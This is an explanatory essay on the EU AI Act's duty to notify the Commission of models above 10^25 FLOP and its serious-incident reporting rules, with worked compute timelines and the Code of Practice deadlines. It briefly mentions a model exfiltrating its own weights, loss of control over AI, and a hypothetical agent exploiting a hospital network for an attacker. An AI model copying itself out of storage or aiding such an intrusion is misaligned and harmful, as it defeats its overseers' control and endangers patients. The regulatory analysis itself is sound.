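# The EU AI Act's notification and serious-incident duties as a warning of sudden AI capability leaps

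## Who must tell Brussels about advanced AI models, and what a warning has to do

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, restate its aims as a better internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. It sorts these into four risk tiers, from banned systems to systems of minimal risk, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

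A shorter part of the Act, Chapter V, covers the models inside those products. It places duties on developers regardless of how their models are later used. Two of these duties require developers to send the European Commission, the EU's executive, information about their most advanced models. Nobody else in Europe has a comparable legal right to information from these companies, which raises the question of whether the two duties could also warn Europe of a sudden jump in what AI can do.

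### Models, providers and the AI Office

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral. The Act's definition contains no number, which makes it hard for developers to know whether it covers their model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large amount of data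 takes about 10^23 of them. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP because it does one thing. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines this as risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful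 manipulation.

A model can enter this class because it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the panel of 60 independent experts that supports the Act's enforcement. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

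It is hard to judge whether a particular model is among the "most advanced", so the Act uses training compute, the total number of operations used to create the model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. In March 2025 the Commission wrote in its question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models.

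The legal condition therefore depends on a model's capabilities, while the practical trigger is the amount of computation used to train it. According to the Commission's guidelines, the level that counts as high-impact capabilities changes over time, because the most advanced models of one year are ordinary the next. The trigger stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission concedes in the same guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. However, developers can estimate it fairly easily and early. A company allocates its chips before the main training run begins, so it can know the compute figure before it has a model to test.

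The duties fall on the provider. In the amended text that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The Commission's guidelines work through the common cases:

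- A company that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is still the provider.
- A company that commissions a model from a contractor and releases it is the provider, and the contractor is not.
- A company outside the EU is a provider as soon as it supplies the model there, and it must first appoint a representative in the Union.
- A company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

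Supply can take many forms, including a download, a chatbot, a phone app, or an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The guidelines also count some internal use, where a company runs the model in processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. A free and open-source licence exempts providers of ordinary general-purpose models from some paperwork, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The rules are harder to apply when a company trains a very capable model and keeps it in the laboratory. Article 2(8), the research exemption, excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market, but the Commission holds that certain duties begin during development if the company intends to market the model.

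The messages go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 3 describes it as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, so no national regulator can open its own case under Chapter V. A Commission official quoted by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the office's staff at 145 in July 2026.

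### The two duties and their dates

Under the notification duty in Article 52, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has met, or is going to meet, the condition for presuming that it has high-impact capabilities. Under the serious-incident duty in Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a systemic-risk model must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures.

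Both kinds of message travel through EU SEND, a secure platform on which providers also file the longer safety documents that some of them have promised under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 for showing compliance with the Act. The rules behind all this took effect in steps:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act entered into force, though almost none of it applied yet.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply, notification and incident reporting among them.
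- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties, including by fines.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

The first three dates appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the last in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a year, providers had binding duties but the Commission could not punish a breach. The July 2025 guidelines state that the duties still applied during that year, and the Commission could already take some decisions, such as designating a model as posing systemic risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the date for older models, as the consolidated text in *Entry into force, application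 dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

In the Commission's reading, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and whatever the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. The guidelines apply the extra time to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so it seems a provider could take a model it released in early 2025, improve it greatly through further training, and still have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear how many such models are still in active development. Companies replace their leading models quickly, and each replacement narrows this gap.

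### What a warning has to do

A capability leap is a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is much faster or larger than governments had planned for. Suppose a health ministry plans its hospitals' network defences on the assumption that the best models find one in ten of the security flaws a skilled attacker would find, and that this share will rise by a few percentage points a year. If a new model finds nine in ten six months later, the ministry no longer has the years it expected to have to prepare.

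Whether the rise in this example counts as a leap depends on what a ministry had planned for as well as on the technology. A much smaller rise could be a leap for a ministry that had planned for nothing. Leaps can come from better training methods or new tools around an existing model, as well as from bigger training runs. None of the seventy or so definitions in Article 3 of the Act covers a sudden rise in capability. The EU's legislators wrote the notification duty to sort models into a legal class and the incident duty to bring harm to a supervisor's attention, so any warning of a leap from either duty would be a by-product.

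To warn of a sudden leap in AI capability, a notification or incident report must come early enough, cover the right models and developers, describe what the model can do, and reach someone who can act on it.

A warning is early enough if it leaves time to prepare before people outside the company can use the new ability, or before the model can do damage from inside it. A developer can meet every legal deadline and still warn too late. If the hospitals need three months to close their worst gaps, a message a week before release helps very little, while one at the start of training might give them half a year. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but it could still be early enough to help protect the next hospital or prepare for the next model.

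A notification duty may fail to cover the model that matters because its training compute stayed under the threshold, its developer has not placed it on the EU market, or the developer has a grace period. The duty may also cover too many models. If thirty models crossed 10^25 FLOP in a year and only one was a leap, the AI Office would receive thirty notifications and need some other way to tell which one to worry about. With a fixed threshold, this problem becomes more likely as training runs grow, which is one reason the Act lets the Commission revise the threshold.

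The difficulty with the content of the warning is that compute measures the resources used to build a model, while a government needs to know what the model can do. The Commission's counting rules add to the problem. A provider need not count compute spent on exploratory research that led only to more efficient training techniques, or on training a larger "parent" model from which it distilled the new one (distillation trains a model on another model's outputs). Either could plausibly produce a leap in capability without raising the compute figure. The AI Office would learn much more from test results, such as how many of the known flaws in a standard set of programs the model found, or how far it got through a simulated attack without help.

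Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from a provider, request access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, fine the provider, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But much of the work of preparing for a leap falls to hospitals, electricity grids and national cyber-security agencies. A warning may therefore have to reach them too, in a form that the AI Office may lawfully share, because the Commission must protect the trade secrets in what it receives. National channels for passing on warnings were limited in March 2026, when Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act.

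The same feature that helps a duty do well on one of these tests may make it do badly on another. Timing and content conflict most directly, because until training ends even the developer has no finished model to examine and can at best offer a forecast. Early warnings will therefore tend to lack detail. They can still be useful if the AI Office follows up with questions while training continues, so its ability to ask and the provider's obligation to answer can partly substitute for detail. Gaps in coverage are harder to fix this way, since the Office can hardly ask about a model that nobody had to report.

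## The two-week notification duty, 2023 to July 2025

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can write a poem, a contract or malicious code has no single intended purpose and did not fit this scheme. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed to leave general-purpose AI outside the Act unless a company offered it for one of the regulated uses. France took the chair in January 2022 and instead drafted duties for developers. The member states agreed on a version of those duties on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left most of the detail to later legislation.

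The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version put duties on the developer of every "foundation model", roughly the same thing under another name, including risk assessment, testing and registration in an EU database. The duties did not depend on size, so a start-up would have had the same ones for its model as OpenAI had for GPT-4. When Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated a common text, Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed light duties for all such models and strict ones for the most capable. The negotiators then needed a way to identify the most capable models.

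France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for models. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and they wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, likewise argued that the Act should regulate products, not models. They all objected to having a strict tier, however it was measured, but Parliament's negotiators would not accept a deal without one.

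The United States had meanwhile set a precedent for measuring by compute. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in the final talks of 6 to 8 December 2023. The Commission later explained that this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. With the American threshold, the new tier would probably have contained no models on the day of the deal. In recital 111 the legislators call 10^25 an initial threshold and give no calculation for it, so they most likely wanted a line just below the best models of the time.

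Researchers have argued about the merits of such a threshold ever since. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it because compute is measurable and grows with the size of a model and its training data, which experiments have linked to capability. The paper recommends counting only the large pre-training run, because measuring again after every later improvement would be impractical. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in July 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps shifting. Small models regularly overtake larger, older ones, and techniques applied after pre-training can add a lot of ability with little compute. The Act partly allows for her point, since the threshold is rebuttable and the Commission can add smaller models.

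### Articles 51 and 52 step by step

Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires providers to judge high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The legislators left the choice of benchmarks to delegated acts, and the European Commission had adopted none when it published its guidelines in July 2025. Developers therefore had no official test or pass mark for telling whether a model was among the most advanced, though they could calculate whether it met the compute presumption.

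The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the provider to notify "without delay", and the two weeks run from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second half of this clause matters most because it can require notice before the model meets the condition. Recital 112 bases it on the "upfront allocation of compute resources" that comes before training.

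The European Commission's guidelines set out a procedure for this. Before the large pre-training run starts, the provider should estimate the total compute it will use. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it must monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify once the total has crossed the threshold or is going to. The test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross, so it does not have to be certain. For models already in training or planned on 2 August 2025, the two weeks ran from that day, so the first deadline was 16 August.

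It is unclear whether a company "knows" enough to trigger the duty when it reserves chips a year ahead for its next model but has not fixed the model's size. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that the notification point be when a company commits resources to pre-training. The Commission's guidelines tie notification to the estimate, which the company can schedule for any time before the run.

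A provider can contest the classification in its notification. It bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The European Commission expects evidence about the model's capabilities, including test results or forecasts of them, and advises providers to add the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The provider must meet all the extra duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

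If the Commission discovers a model that nobody notified, it may itself designate the model, and the provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition. The maximum fine for failing to notify is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, undeclared models are hard to discover. The Joint Research Centre's outside experts considered several ways to check for undeclared training runs, such as protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, but neither Article 51 nor Article 52 sets up any such measure.

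The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, on the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use as a substitute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
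- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and the number of registered end users.

The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This matters when a capability leap comes from adding new tools to an old model. Designation is slower than notification, though, because the Commission has to notice the model and build a case. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

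### What counts as training compute

The Act covers all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, so the EU rejected the simpler option of counting only pre-training. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total. Some in industry objected that little of this data may end up in the final training mix, but the Commission kept the rule.

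Under the Commission's rules, providers can exclude compute used for exploratory research, training parent models for distillation, safety testing, generating synthetic data that anyone can download, and auxiliary models such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would also exclude freely available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. But it starts from the principle that a developer should count all the compute a project uses, and it would require an itemised account.

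A company might train a parent model with 5×10^26 FLOP, keep it in the laboratory, and use 6×10^24 FLOP to distil a smaller model from it for sale. The smaller model may inherit much of the parent's ability while its own total, including the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, stays below 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's counting rules, the company would not have to notify the smaller model. Because of the research exemption, whether it must notify the parent depends on whether it intended to market that model.

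Providers can choose how to make the estimate. The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak number of operations per second for each chip, and U the share of that peak the chips actually reach. The other method works from the model's design. For a common type of large language model, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

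Either method may be off by 30% of the reported figure, so an honest estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, could correspond to a true total slightly above it. This hardly affects the largest models, which exceed the threshold many times over. The Commission also treats its numbers as provisional. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the spring 2025 draft set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the figure adopted in July.

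### When a notification falls due

Take a company that plans to train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 35% of their peak. (The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which would make everything below happen faster.)

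- Speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5×10^19 FLOP per second.
- Time to reach 10^25 FLOP: about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days.
- Time to reach 5×10^26 FLOP: about 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days.

If the run starts on 1 April, it crosses the threshold on 4 April and ends on 13 September. The notification date depends on when the company makes its estimate:

| Start of the two weeks | Notification due | Days left until training ends |
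|---|---|---|
| Estimate made a month ahead, on 1 March | 15 March | 182 |
| Estimate made as the run starts, on 1 April | 15 April | 151 |
| Actual crossing, if the law had no planning clause, on 4 April | 18 April | 148 |

In every case the Commission learns of the model roughly five or six months before training ends, and before the testing that usually precedes a release. A company that estimates its compute at the last moment and takes the full two weeks will have used about 4×10^25 FLOP when its notification arrives, which is four times the threshold but only 8% of the planned run.

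The planning clause adds little here, because such a large cluster crosses the threshold almost immediately. It matters much more for models whose training compute ends just above the threshold. With 5,000 of the same chips, a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP takes 79 days and crosses the threshold on day 66. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, the notification would be due on day 80, after training had finished. With the planning clause, it is due on day 14 at the latest.

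These dates are the duty's most useful feature as a warning, but they depend on a company's own estimate and on the European Commission's view that the duty applies during the development of models meant for the market. A company that decides to sell a model only after training it could argue that it had no duty to notify before that decision.

A provider that has notified a model does not have to notify again when it develops that model further, because the Commission treats the later work as part of the same model's life. If the company above spent another 2×10^26 FLOP improving its finished model, it would owe no new notification, however much better the model became. If a different company did the same work, it would have used compute equal to 40% of the original. That exceeds the one-third limit, so it would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have to notify. If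 it could not find out or estimate the original compute, the limit would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24.

The European Commission justifies the stricter rule for outsiders on the grounds that the original provider cannot foresee how outsiders' changes affect the risk. It expects the original provider to assess risk continuously instead. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means that the original provider notifies the Commission only once, near the start of a model's life, and not again until its next large pre-training run.

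### What a notification contains

The Act requires the notification to include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the European Commission reads this as covering in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the provider estimated it. The company in the example could report 5.0×10^26 FLOP, explain that it multiplied the number of chips by hours, peak speed and utilisation, and list its assumptions.

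The AI Office would learn from this that someone is training a model on a scale that few companies can afford. It could also compare the figure with those in earlier notifications and ask questions if it were ten times higher than any before. However, the notification need not include test results, a forecast of capabilities, an account of new training methods or a planned release date. Two companies could send identical figures for models of very different ability. The fullest notifications would probably come from providers who claim that their model is *not* among the most advanced, since only they must support the claim with evidence about what it can do. A provider that accepts the classification has no reason to volunteer such evidence at this stage. Signatories of the Code of Practice give a fuller account later, in the Model Report they send around release.

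The gap is wider for models that reach the frontier with little compute. Article 52(1) refers to the capability condition, not the 10^25 figure, so its wording covers them too. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's page likewise lists both the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as triggers for notification. But in a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission recognises only two triggers until it adopts a delegated act: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a systemic-risk model beyond the one-third limit.

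The Chinese company DeepSeek is a real example of this problem. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3 and reported results close to those of the leading American models. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation, applied to the active parameters, gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Under the narrower reading, a company in DeepSeek's position would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would probably do so after release, based on public test results.

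I suspect the footnote's reading is the only workable one for now, because a company can hardly notify within two weeks of passing a test that nobody has defined.

This narrow trigger will last until the Commission sets benchmarks by delegated act. A strong benchmark result on a small model could then start the two-week notification period, but only once training is finished and the model can be tested.

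### Models above the threshold, and the public record

The threshold has also become less selective. It covered about two models at the time of the political deal in December 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. These are outside estimates of models worldwide, some of which may never have come to the EU market. The total must be higher by late 2026, because the count is cumulative and a cluster like the one in the example can reach 10^25 FLOP in days. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

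According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary. Raising it would reduce routine notifications, but more models like DeepSeek's would then fall below the only clear trigger for notification. Raising the threshold therefore makes sense only together with a capability benchmark.

The EU's amendments of July 2026, known as the digital omnibus, did not change the notification duty. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its online text of the Act, and it marks none in Article 52. The evidence that Article 51 and Annex XIII are also unchanged is less direct. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists eleven changes and concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The recitals on the AI Office and the codes of practice, in the Official Journal of the European Union,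 explain a change to Article 56(6) that ended the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. They mention no change to the threshold or the designation criteria.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. The trade-secret clause probably keeps a model off the list during training, since an entry would reveal the company's plans to competitors. The Commission confirms in its 2026 answer page on enforcement that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, but it names no notified models and gives no count. It is unclear whether a list is public anywhere, or how many notifications the AI Office has received.

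## The serious-incident duty and its deadlines, July to November 2025

The notification duty gives the AI Office a compute figure near the start of a model's life, while the serious-incident duty concerns harm the model contributes to later. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

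The clause does not set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and the Code of Practice gives the practical details.

### The harms in Article 3(49)

The draft guidance of the European Commission (2025) quotes the opening of the definition. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

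- The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health. The Code counts mental as well as physical health, so a chatbot that drives a user into a severe psychosis could qualify.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers end within hours might not count.
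- An infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. This could cover a recruitment program that systematically rejects women, or a leak of medical records.
- Serious harm to property or the environment, for example when an AI agent mishandles the controls of a chemical plant and causes a spill.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a program misreads a scan and a doctor acts on the result, the program has contributed to any resulting harm, even though the doctor made the decision.

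However, the definition fits the duty badly, because it refers to AI systems while the duty falls on companies that develop models. Suppose a small firm builds a triage assistant for clinics on another company's model, and the assistant sends home a patient who then dies of a heart attack. The small firm may hear from the clinic or the family. The model's developer has at most a log of text that passed through its interface, and nothing in the log shows that anyone died. If the developer released the model for download, it has no log. Recital 115 partly closes this gap by referring to serious incidents caused by a model's development or use, but it does not explain how the developer is supposed to find out about them.

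The definition also requires that harm has already happened. If a hospital's defenders stop an AI-driven attack in time, it has led to none of the listed harms, however skilful it was. This severely limits the duty's usefulness as a warning of new capabilities, because a model could display a new ability many times before anyone gets hurt.

### Who wrote the Code, who signed it and what signing changes

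The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, according to a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. There were 13 experts, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Matthias Samwald, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the working groups, and six vice-chairs assisted them.

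The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. On 1 August it confirmed the Code as an official way to show compliance and named the first companies to sign. Kroet (2025) counted 26. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories that develop systemic-risk models, so it probably changes nothing for a company like Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

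Meta refused to sign any of the code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained on 18 July of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The trade publication TechInformed reported that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the 2026 list.

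The duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not a provider signs the Code. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply. For a signatory, meeting the Code's deadline is good evidence that it reported an incident "without undue delay", but not conclusive evidence, as the Code makes clear. A provider that has not signed must convince the Commission by other means. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

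Meta must therefore report serious incidents like everyone else, but no text sets a deadline in days for it. The Commission would probably use the Code's deadlines to judge what counts as undue delay. Meta could reply that a voluntary code cannot bind a company that rejected it, and the Court of Justice might have to decide. The July 2026 amendments do not settle this. Under the new Article 56(6), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties in Article 55 and publishes the result.

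### What signatories promise to report, and when

The Code's ninth safety commitment deals with serious incidents. The details below follow the unofficial copy of the full text that Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, keeps online (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

To find incidents, signatories must consider the methods that the Code suggests for monitoring models on the market, and review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, companies that build on or modify the model, and other outsiders to report incidents to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

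For each serious incident, signatories must record and report at least the following, to the best of their knowledge:

1. the start and end dates, or the best estimate of them;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on how the model was involved;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
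7. what it recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do;
8. a root-cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns from the company's monitoring that probably have a connection to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The initial report must contain items 1 to 7. Its deadline depends on the type of harm and is counted from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

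| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

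Model weights are a trained model's parameters, and self-exfiltration means that the model itself copies them out of secure storage.

A signatory must meet the same deadlines even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a power failure, so the drafters seem to have ranked harms by how quickly they can spread rather than by severity.

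While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one, with updates and whatever it has learned about items 8 and 9. It must submit a final report covering all nine items no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years.

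The cybersecurity deadline is hard to reconcile with the Act. The glossary of the safety chapter gives the Act's definitions priority, so a signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The theft of a model's weights might then not count as a serious incident. On the opposite reading, the drafters treated breaches as serious incidents in their own right by giving them a separate deadline. The second reading seems closer to what the drafters wanted, but the first has the stronger basis in law. A provider that wanted to contest the Code's scope, as Kaplan did in general terms, could start with the first reading.

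If several similar incidents occur within the reporting deadlines, the signatory may include them in the reports on the first one. Twenty similar break-ins could therefore arrive as a single file, so the AI Office would have to read the contents, not just count the reports, to notice that a certain kind of attack had become common.

### One breach and its reports

On Monday 1 March 2027, an AI company notices that someone has used an agent built on its model to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. The logs show the same day that the model found the security flaw and wrote the code to exploit it. Because the theft infringes data protection law as well as breaching the hospital's security, it should count as a serious incident on either reading of the Code. If the company uses the full time allowed for each report, the sequence is:

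- Saturday 6 March: the initial report, with items 1 to 7.
- Saturday 3 April: the first intermediate report.
- Saturday 1 May: the second intermediate report.
- Thursday 20 May: the company has closed the attacker's accounts, retrained the model to refuse such requests and reassessed the risk, so the incident is resolved.
- Monday 19 July: the final report, with all nine items.

These dates assume calendar days. The Code uses the term "business days" elsewhere but not for these deadlines.

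If the Code had no separate deadline for breaches, the company would have until 16 March, the limit for an infringement of fundamental rights. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the initial report would probably be due on 3 March, because the shortest deadline should apply. If the company had read about the break-in on 1 March but found the link to its own model only on 22 March, it could report as late as 27 March. The Code gives no deadline for establishing the link, so a company that investigates slowly has more time to report.

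The initial report would be the more useful one for other hospitals. It must describe the chain of events and include any recommendations the company has for the authorities, for example that all hospitals with the same software should close the flaw. The root-cause analysis matters more for assessing what the model can do, because it would show whether the attacker gave detailed instructions or the model worked out the attack alone. The intermediate reports must include this analysis if it is available, but a company that has not finished it can wait until 19 July, 20 weeks after the discovery. The AI Office could demand the analysis sooner through a formal request.

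### The template of November 2025 and the rules for high-risk systems

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the Code's incident commitment, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission wanted consistent and transparent reporting, according to the summary of its statement in MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), and a common form does make reports from different companies easier to compare. But the Code's list covers one event and its causes, so a form that follows it would not normally collect test results or other general evidence of a model's abilities.

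The Commission has also stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The Commission also expects providers to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because logs and other evidence are easily lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of one. This is sensible advice, but following it also creates a record that the Commission or a court could later use against the company.

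Article 73 sets separate rules for serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, and these rules are easily confused with the duty on model providers. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 and consulted on it until 7 November, three days after the template for models appeared. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft applies only to high-risk systems. Model providers can use the draft's interpretation of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), since the same definition applies to them, but the Commission has not said that this interpretation applies to models.

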